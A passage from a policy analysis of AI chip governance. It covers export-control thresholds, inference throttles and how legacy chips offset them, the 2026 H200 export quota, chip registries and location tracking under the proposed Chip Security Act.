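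The limit applied to each machine separately, but buyers could link several machines into a cluster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective for this reason in *Export Controls* (2000). Engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from readily available parts. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 ordinary computers could in theory reach that total. A research centre in India had such a cluster, and an Indian facility on the US government's list of buyers who might divert technology to weapons programmes was advertising another.

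GAO's evidence also shows why using more machines did not fully make up for using slower ones. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without software from a vendor, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Some military problems were also better suited to a single large machine. Inference requests avoid much of this trouble because they are independent of one another, so a per-machine limit is easier to get around with language models than it was with weapons simulations.

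Experts had suggested replacing the MTOPS limit with a licence requirement for any machine with eight or more processors. That would still limit each machine rather than the buyer, and GAO found that it would not solve the clustering problem. Another idea was to rate each machine as if the buyer had filled all its empty processor slots, but critics said buyers could still link the machines after delivery. Congress had asked for a yearly assessment of the cumulative effect of licensed exports, but the law didn't require it to cover computers below the limit, which needed no licence.

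In January 2001 the government raised the limit again, to 85,000 MTOPS, citing the power of clustered personal computers as one reason. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006), so the 1996 limit would have applied to many office machines.

### The AI chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The US returned to per-unit limits in October 2022, this time for AI chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was above 4,800 and it could also move data to and from other chips at more than 600 gigabytes per second (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and the H100 about 15,800.

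Nvidia slowed the links between chips without reducing the chips' arithmetic speed. The A800, which replaced the A100 in China, has 400-gigabyte-per-second links, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. An Nvidia spokesperson says in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* that the hardware "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. Nvidia later made the H800, a cut-down H100, for the same market.

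Slower links hold back training much more than inference. A fleet of A800s should produce nearly as many tokens as the same number of A100s, at least for models that fit on one chip or a few. In the formula, *s* was close to 1 for most inference.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed link speed from the definition of a controlled chip. That change alone brought the A800 and H800 under control, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia stock falls after US government restricts export of H800, A800*. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence.

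The bureau also added a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 came under the main control if its density was 5.92 or higher. According to Export Compliance Daily, the bureau wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them.

The density threshold makes combining chips more expensive. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. To supply the same TPP with chips just under the 5.92 density threshold, a manufacturer needs at least 2,670 square millimetres of silicon, more than three times as much. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is exempt from the density threshold, but matching one H100 takes about ten of them. By the earlier table, that multiplies the cost by nearly five even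 at a proportional price, though putting several small chips in one server could reduce this. Neither threshold limits how many chips a buyer may have.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new thresholds. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and its price fell by less than that. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on H20s in 2025 bought about 0.32 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s, so the chips for a given amount of arithmetic cost about three times as much. (Epoch AI uses one typical price per chip and warns that prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain.)

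Decode, by contrast, depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which the thresholds did not restrict, and IFP notes that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. An H20 cost $11,500, less than half the $26,000 that Epoch AI uses as the price of an H100. A company that mainly generates text could therefore match a fleet of H100s while spending less than half as much on chips.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that Nvidia made about 1.46 million H20s in 2024 and 2025. Together they have the arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s. But if each one decodes at least as fast as an H100, they can generate tokens at least as fast as 1.46 million H100s.

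### When there are no extra chips to buy

The cost formula assumes that someone can make and power the extra chips. When factories are running at full capacity, an owner may not be able to buy more chips at any reasonable price. The shortage then caps the fleet's total inference rate, which the per-chip throttle alone does not do.

How much a shortage matters depends on the kind of throttle. Two B30As contain the same two dies and eight memory stacks as one B300, so a company that restores its rate with B30As uses no more silicon or memory than before. Restoring the rate with slowed full-size chips takes much more of both, five times as much at *s* = 0.2.

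If every new chip carried such a throttle and factories could not expand, the total capacity of new chips would fall by 80%. One rich company could still recover its original rate by outbidding others for chips, but not every company could do so.

China has come closest to this situation. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about 40% of the B300's memory bandwidth and about one-fifth of its TPP, the same fraction that an 80% throttle would leave. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 Blackwell chips. By the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, 384 Ascends have about 1.8 times the arithmetic speed and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of 72 Nvidia B200s.

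The advantage is smaller in practice. DeepSeek measured the 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% on paper, and Huawei's links between chips have less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Nvidia's best Blackwell servers also do 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as Huawei's system, according to IFP. Even so, Huawei can largely make up for weaker chips by using more of them in a single system, but it is limited in how many such systems it can build.

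*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, collects estimates of Huawei's output. The US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million processor dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of high-bandwidth memory. A 910C needs two dies, so the memory shortage would have cut Huawei's possible output by well over half.

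The forecasts for 2026 differ more. McGuire assumes one million Huawei chips in his main case and two million in a deliberately generous one. IFP's range is equivalent to 310,000 to 800,000 Ascend 910Cs. IFP also calculates that China's own memory production in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000, so anything beyond that depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Matching the 4.34 million B300 equivalents that IFP expects from Nvidia in 2026 would take about 22 million 910Cs.

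McGuire and IFP both support export controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, just as Huang has a commercial reason to stress its strength. But even in McGuire's case, which is generous to Huawei, the company has only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, so it would still be far behind if the estimate were off by a lot. In the same case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

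China's chip shortage is partly an intended result of export controls. The US and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 the US has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. Both limit how many chips China can make.

Electricity can also limit a fleet. Suppose a data centre with a fixed power supply is filled with throttled chips, each of which has a fraction *s* of the unthrottled chip's rate and draws a fraction *e* of its power. The data centre can run 1/*e* times as many chips, so its total rate changes by a factor of *s*/*e*. An H20 server has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 server and draws 41% of the power, so a site full of H20s does about 36% as much arithmetic as the same site full of H200s. Once the site is using all its power, the owner can't raise the total rate by buying more of the same chips without also getting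 more power.

This limit is weaker in China, which has several times the generating capacity of the US and can more easily power inefficient systems like the CloudMatrix. It is also weaker for chips designed from the start for lower throughput. If a B30A draws as little power as IFP assumes, a site full of B30As would do slightly more arithmetic than the same site full of B300s.

A country short of chips can also get them illicitly. Through 2024, Huawei reportedly obtained 2.9 million dies illicitly from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts are known to have taken apart contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. In IFP's scenarios, smuggling 4% of US output cuts the US lead from 31 to about 12.

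Chip supply is also growing. IFP forecast that US companies' output would rise from 3.67 million B300 equivalents in 2025 to 6.89 million in 2026. If output kept growing at that rate, it would reach five times its 2025 level in about two and a half years. A year's production, with every chip throttled by 80%, would then provide as much total throughput as 2025's production would unthrottled.

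## Making up the loss with older chips that have no throttle

A rule that requires a throttle on new chips does not affect the chips already in data centres. Their owners can keep running them at full speed, rent them out or sell them. The rule therefore does not lower the world's total inference rate when it takes effect, but it slows the growth of that total from then on.

### How long the old stock matters

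Take the total rate on that day as 1, and suppose that without a throttle it would double every *T* months. After *t* months the total would be 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>. If no chips retire, the old ones still supply 1 of that, and new ones supply the remaining 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> − 1. The throttle multiplies only the new chips' part by *s*, so legacy chips supply this share of the total:

$$\text{legacy share} = \frac{1}{1 + s\,(2^{t/T} - 1)}$$

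With *T* = 10 and *s* = 0.2, the share is 79% after one year and 31% after three. Without a throttle on new chips, it would be 44% after one year and 8% after three.

Setting the share to one half gives the time at which throttled chips catch up with legacy ones:

$$t_{1/2} = T \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

For *T* = 10, this is 10 months without a throttle, 16 months at *s* = 0.5, 26 months at *s* = 0.2 and 35 months at *s* = 0.1. A tighter throttle therefore keeps old chips important for longer. Once *s* is small, each halving of *s* adds almost another doubling time.

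The throttle also takes years to reach its nominal strength. With the same numbers, an 80% throttle leaves the world's total inference rate 45% lower after one year than it would have been without the throttle, and 73% lower after three. Even so, the total after three years is 3.2 times what it was at the start.

All this assumes that manufacturers sell as many chips as they would have without the throttle. If buyers order extra throttled chips to make up for the loss, the legacy share falls sooner, but only because the total is higher. If they rush to buy before the deadline, the legacy stock is larger from the start.

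Nvidia's second-to-last change of chip generation, from Ampere to Hopper, gives a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere, which includes the A100, made up 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2022 and 21% two years later. Its share fell mainly because Hopper, which includes the H100, had grown to 77% of the total. Ampere's own capacity fell only about 8% between the spring and the end of 2024. If every Hopper chip had carried an 80% throttle and Nvidia had sold the same number, Ampere and older chips would have supplied 60% of the total at the end of 2024, instead of 23%.

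### Growth and retirement

A doubling time of 10 months matches Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter across several chip designers had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

That second estimate measures growth in new sales, while *T* describes the whole stock. The two growth rates converge if sales keep growing steadily, because recent sales soon far exceed all earlier ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. So nine months is a reasonable value for *T*, as long as sales keep growing at this pace.

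Chips do retire, however. If a fraction *L* of the original legacy capacity is still running after *t* months, and total unthrottled capacity still doubles every *T* months, the formula becomes

$$\text{legacy share} = \frac{L}{L + s\,(2^{t/T} - L)}$$

The next table uses *T* = 9. The last column adds retirement, assuming that chip lifetimes average five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI does in its estimate of the stock of Nvidia chips. Because most chips in a fast-growing stock are young, 88% of the legacy capacity survives two years and 52% survives four.

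| Years after the rule | No throttle | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.2, with retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 57% | 77% | 87% | 76% |
| 2 | 16% | 27% | 48% | 65% | 45% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 19% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 20% | 6% |

Retirement makes little difference for two years but a substantial difference after that. The size of the difference depends on how long chips last, and the evidence on that is limited. Epoch AI's five-year lifetime is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between figures from two clusters. A cluster of 18,688 Nvidia Titan chips recorded an average of one failure per chip every 2.9 years over a six-year period. During Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or one per chip every nine years.

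If every failure were permanent, about 36% of the legacy stock would survive three years at the Titan rate and 72% at the H100 rate. At *s* = 0.2, the surviving chips would supply 10% or 19% of the total, respectively. But many failures are repairable, so Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on how long chips last.

Reports from operators suggest that chips last longer. Goedecke, a blogger, relays two such claims. Google said that some of its own AI chips were still in full use after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Neither claim includes the number of chips that failed, and both companies benefit if their hardware seems durable.

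Chips are often retired from the most demanding work well before they fail. For the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a leading model. Chips can still run inference after that, so this figure is a poor guide to when they stop producing tokens.

A throttle on new chips would probably also keep older chips in use longer. Owners usually retire a working chip because a new one would make better use of the same space and electricity. If the new chip can run at only a fifth of its full speed, they have much less reason to replace the old one. The figures in the retirement column are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

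These shares all measure arithmetic capacity, but newer chips have improved more at some kinds of inference than at arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, which doubles capacity about every five and a half months, and with *s* = 0.2, the legacy share (without retirement) would be 58% after one year. After three years it would be 5% instead of 25%. Old chips may therefore matter for two years rather than four when running agents, though one year is a short period to extrapolate from, especially since buyers were moving to new hardware designs at the time.

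### What an old chip delivers

An old chip outproduces a throttled new one if its rate is more than *s* times the new chip's unthrottled rate. For example, the LMSYS figure of 2,800 tokens per second for an H100 is 1.6 times the 1,730 that a GB300 running a similar DeepSeek model would produce under an 80% throttle. The comparison favors the H100, because the LMSYS figure covers only the machines doing decode, while the GB300 also had to process the prompts.

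This advantage doesn't last if the throttle is a percentage of each chip's speed. A throttled Vera Rubin chip, from the generation after the GB300, would produce roughly 4,300 to 6,400 tokens per second, more than an H100. If the rule set a fixed maximum speed for every new chip, the H100 would stay ahead for as long as it worked.

Old chips are better suited to decode than to prefill. The A100 has about 32% of the H100's arithmetic speed but about 60% of its memory bandwidth. An owner with both generations can use the new chips to process prompts and the old ones to generate the answers.

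That division of labour could undermine a throttle that mainly slows one phase. The Princeton team's L2 latency throttle slows decode, and under it the operator with 30 chips for prefill and 70 for decode needed 381 throttled chips. If the operator can get legacy chips that decode at 60% of the speed of an unthrottled new chip, it needs 148 chips in total, with 31 throttled chips for prefill and 117 legacy chips for decode.

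Mixing generations in this way has drawbacks. The new chips have to send each request's KV cache to the old ones, and long prompts produce large caches. Old chips also have less memory. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes, so holding the 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6 would take at least seven of them, not counting memory for caches. Those seven would have to exchange data for every token, over slower links than newer chips have. Limits like these may explain the fast growth in agent capacity, since the index used for that estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Old hardware is likely to do best with smaller models, short prompts and work that can wait.

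Electricity is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a GB300 up to 1,400. At the rates above, the H100 uses about 0.25 joules per token, roughly 50% more than the unthrottled GB300's 0.16. A throttled GB300 that still drew full power would use 0.81 joules per token. It would match the H100's energy per token only if throttling also cut its power draw to less than a third of the maximum.

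These differences in energy use amount to only a few cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips are rated for. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would then cost about 1.4 cents on an H100, 0.9 cents on an unthrottled GB300 and 4.5 cents on a throttled one at full power. Energy per token matters more where the supply of power is fixed. An owner short of power might get more tokens from H100s than from the throttled chips meant to replace them.

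### Who can get the old chips

Buying an older chip with no throttle moves capacity from one owner to another. This can restore the buyer's total inference rate, but it raises the world's total only if the chip was idle. How much capacity buyers can recover this way depends on how many older chips other owners will sell or rent.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. Few have been resold. Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's chips typically stay in their first data centre for three years, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, because that total has grown about twelvefold in three years. A twelfth of 16 million is about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, which is less than OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

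A throttle would raise the price of old chips and bring more of them onto the market. Chips normally lose value fast, and A100s and H100s seem to have sold for about half their original price two years after release. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.3 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s. If a throttle cut the GB300's throughput by 80% and its price stayed the same, that dollar would buy only 0.47 times as much. A buyer who cared only about arithmetic would then do better with an H100 until its price rose from $26,000 to about $56,000.

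If Nvidia cut the GB300's price in proportion to its speed, this premium would disappear, and an H100 would be worth about $11,000 to the same buyer. How hard companies will compete for old chips therefore depends on the price of throttled ones.

A company can use legacy chips without buying them. Cloud providers rent out old chips as well as new ones, and would presumably rent unthrottled chips to the highest bidder. A company that already rents most of its hardware, as OpenAI does, could shift towards old chips this way.

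### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In 2021 a manufacturer throttled its new graphics cards when they were used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but didn't throttle its older ones. Graphics cards draw the images in video games, and miners were buying so many that players couldn't get them. Mining consisted of computing hashes, a kind of numerical fingerprint, and a miner's income depended on how many hashes its cards could compute per second.

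In response, Nvidia made its new RTX 3060 card detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%, as Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Games ran at full speed. The company later put the limiter on other new cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate".

With its limiter on, the RTX 3060 computed 20 to 25 million hashes per second instead of 40 to 45 million, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*. That makes *s* a little over 0.5.

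Cards already on the market kept their full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* pointed out that owners of earlier cards in the same generation could stay on old drivers (the software that runs the card), which had no limiter. A limited card ran at about half speed, so two did the work of one unlimited card of the same model. A miner should have been willing to pay about twice as much for the unlimited card, or more, since two cards also take up more space and may use more electricity.

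The price gap between limited and unlimited versions of the same card in the same week could help test this. A rise in the price of unlimited cards after February 2021 would be weak evidence of the limiter's effect, because the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose and fell several-fold during 2021 and 2022, raising and lowering the value of every card that could mine it. The same-week gap is a better measure because the ether price affects both versions. However, the gap also reflects demand from gamers, who had no reason to prefer either version.

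The network's total hash rate is even harder to interpret. When ether was expensive, miners bought more cards and switched on old ones, so the total could rise no matter how well the limiter worked. It could also fall just because mining had become unprofitable. Limited cards also added to the total, at half speed. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which ended the experiment before old cards had time to wear out.

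The day Nvidia announced the limiter, it also announced a separate line of processors for professional miners, without display outputs and designed for efficient mining, so it wasn't trying to lower the total mining rate. Wuebbling says the two were meant to steer miners towards one product and gamers towards another. An AI throttle with exemptions for approved buyers would create a similar second line of unthrottled chips, which would add to the stock of older chips for as long as the exemptions lasted.

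Nvidia had said that a secure link between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent the limiter's removal, but miners defeated it and got an RTX 3060 back to about 45 million hashes per second. In calculating a fleet's total inference rate, a chip whose throttle has failed counts as another legacy chip. The miners had a financial motive and physical access to the cards, as would many owners of AI chips.

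### Slowing, buying or outlasting the old stock

The quickest remedy would be a firmware update that slows the chips already in service. An update can't add the Princeton circuits to a finished chip, but existing chips can already run at lower clock speeds, so firmware could impose a cruder limit that would also slow other work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and rates how ready each is for use. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have suggested adding some logic so that these counters can enforce limits. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip's work but the weakest against a determined opponent, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging.

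The H100 also checks at startup that its firmware has a valid signature. This makes it harder for owners to install altered firmware, but it doesn't force them to install a new version. Cloud companies under the regulator's jurisdiction would probably comply, but owners elsewhere could refuse.

A few refusals substantially raise the legacy stock's output. If the owners of 90% of legacy capacity install an update with *s* = 0.2 and the rest do not, the legacy stock produces 28% of its old output, and more than a third of that comes from the 10% of capacity without the update.

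The update costs little to distribute, but the chips' owners would bear the loss. An 80% cut to the chips running at the end of 2025 would remove the equivalent of nearly 13 million H100s, and the owners would want compensation.

A regulator could use a register of unthrottled chips to see who is able to use them, though registration would not slow the chips. Ansari expects chip registries to be workable in the near term. Registries are usually designed to track each chip from the factory onwards, so the owners of chips already sold would have to declare them.

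**Buy-back.** A government could buy legacy chips and destroy them. At $26,000 per H100 equivalent, buying the 16 million running at the end of 2025 would cost about $420 billion. The price would depend on the throttle. If throttled chips were priced in proportion to their speed, owners might accept about $11,000, or $180 billion in total. If throttled chips sold at full price with *s* = 0.2, owners could demand $56,000, or nearly $900 billion in total. These sums exclude servers and buildings, which the owners could reuse.

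Buying only the oldest chips would be much cheaper but would achieve little, because the Volta generation, which came before Ampere, provided 2% of Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2024. Delay would also raise the cost, because the stock grows about 2.5-fold a year at the current pace.

The last remedy is to wait for new chips to replace the older ones, which needs no new law or money but takes years. Ansari quotes the researcher James Petrie, who says that hardware takes years to design and make, "and longer still for new AI accelerators to displace older ones". For controls built into the chip, Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years until enough chips have them. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more. The estimate is for metering and similar controls, not specifically for throttles,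 which might be simpler.

Every chip sold while the throttle is being developed becomes a legacy chip. With a doubling time of nine months, the stock quadruples in 18 months, so if development took that long, three quarters of the legacy capacity when the rule took effect would consist of chips that didn't exist when development began. If development took four years, the share would be 97%.

After the four years of deployment that follow, legacy chips would supply only a small share of the total under a moderate throttle, between 6% and 11% at *s* = 0.2. RAND has described a licensing scheme with a much deeper throttle, under which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. If all new chips ran at 1%, legacy chips would still supply more than half of the total after four years, even as they are retired.

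Manufacturers could shorten the wait by building the throttle into chips now and leaving it off. If a rule later required the throttle, an update or an expired licence would switch it on, and those chips would not count as legacy. Ansari expects the main objection to such remote control to be political, because it would give the few states that produce the chips power over everyone who imports them.

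Waiting also works only if new chips keep arriving quickly. Legacy chips lose importance because throttled ones outnumber them, and a limit on the number of new chips would slow this. If such a limit stretched the doubling time from nine months to 18, then at *s* = 0.2 and without retirement, the world's total inference rate after three years would be 1.6 times its starting level instead of four times, but legacy chips would supply 63% of it instead of 25%. A regulator who limited the number of new chips would therefore have to watch more closely who held the old ones.

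## Counting chips and limiting how many a party holds

To limit how many chips a party holds, a government must count them and set a ceiling. It can count chips when they leave the factory, when they cross a border or once they are in a data centre. Proposals tend to be more definite about the count than the ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would cap how many chips factories may produce.

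### The US rule of January 2026

A US export rule of 15 January 2026 is the closest thing in force to a joint limit on speed and number. Until then, the US by default refused licences to sell its better AI chips to China. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

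These limits are fairly loose for inference. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, compared with about 60,000 and 8,000 for the B300. Replacing one B300 takes about 1.7 H200s in decode and up to four in prefill.

The rule also sets a quota. The exporter must show that the aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the US. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so this is simply a ratio of chips:

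$$X_j \le 0.5\,U_j(t)$$

Here *X* is the number of chips of product *j* exported to China and Macau. *U* is the number shipped to US customers between the product's first commercial sale and the date of the licence application, *t*.

If US customers have bought 1 million chips of some model, exporters may send China 500,000. If US customers then buy another 400,000, the ceiling rises to 700,000 without any new government decision. Because *U* is cumulative, the ceiling never falls, even if US companies scrap the chips they bought. Each product has its own ceiling, so a company with two qualifying products has two. The rule's opening summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the US in January 2026, which would prevent new products from getting their own ceilings, but the amended regulations omit that condition.

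Under this ratio, a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has a ceiling of zero because it has no US sales.

The quota doesn't depend on how many AI chips China already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can already use about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The quota also applies to the country as a whole, with no limit on any one buyer.

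The exporter counts the chips from its own sales records, and the bureau says it will routinely check the figures. The rule also requires an independent US laboratory to review every shipment, but the laboratory checks what the chips can do, not how many there are. It may test a representative sample of each batch.

The bureau says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the US, and to keep exports from taking factory capacity away from US buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Critics of the sales said the chips would help modernise China's military and erode the US lead in AI, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.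 The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found the overall policy hard to interpret, because Congress was considering limits on China's remote access to chips in the same month the government reopened sales.

The quota supports part of the government's case. Licensed sales of any one chip to China can't exceed half the number US customers have bought, and US customers also buy Blackwell chips, which China can't buy. But the comparison leaves out Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips, so it can't guarantee anything about the two countries' totals. Critics worry about how many chips China has in absolute terms, and the quota lets that number grow.

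### What happened to the approved chips

The US approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited by Reuters. If all of them were H200s, the 50% ratio would require US sales of at least 1.8 million. They would also add about 45% to the computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

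In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was admitting H200s one licence at a time. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

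AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from 6 November, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Total import approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, according to an earlier report, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. China's import licences were therefore closer to a limit on chips per party than anything in the US rule.

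On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In early December, Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

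Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. At $26,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that is about 92,000 chips. If few had shipped by mid-July, either most of the 600,000 were chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold, or the two sources overestimated the stockpile.

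AsiaOne reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. That is more than three times the number of chips the US had licensed by May, and the order's total list price is over $35 billion. Nvidia may not deliver all the cards, but the orders show how buyers can respond when a government limits the number of fast chips and does not count slower ones.

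### Registers from factory to data centre

With a chip register, a regulator would know how many chips each owner has. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the regulator tracks each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in an approved data centre. Transferring a chip requires permission, which is denied by default.

Counting at the factory is practical because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could halt production if tracking failed, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory capable of making leading AI chips.

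For chips already sold, a register relies on owners' declarations, which can be only partly checked against public information. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. (Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents.) Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

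A regulator can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large data centres. The owner is also often not the user, as with the chips OpenAI uses.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply reveals little about distance, because networks add delays. The method can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than Beijing, but it can't distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

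A location check can't count chips that don't reply. Someone who smuggles a chip can disconnect it from the internet, and the regulator will notice only if it has a register of the chips that should reply.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As drafted, it allows inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions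 that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for customers.

In early December 2026, the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

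Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also says that tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, so if the tool covers close to 100,000, that is at most about 0.5% of them.

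Location tracking shows a regulator where chips are but does not limit how many a buyer may have. Nvidia leaves it to Congress and the administration to limit the types and quantities of chips exported, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

### Inspection

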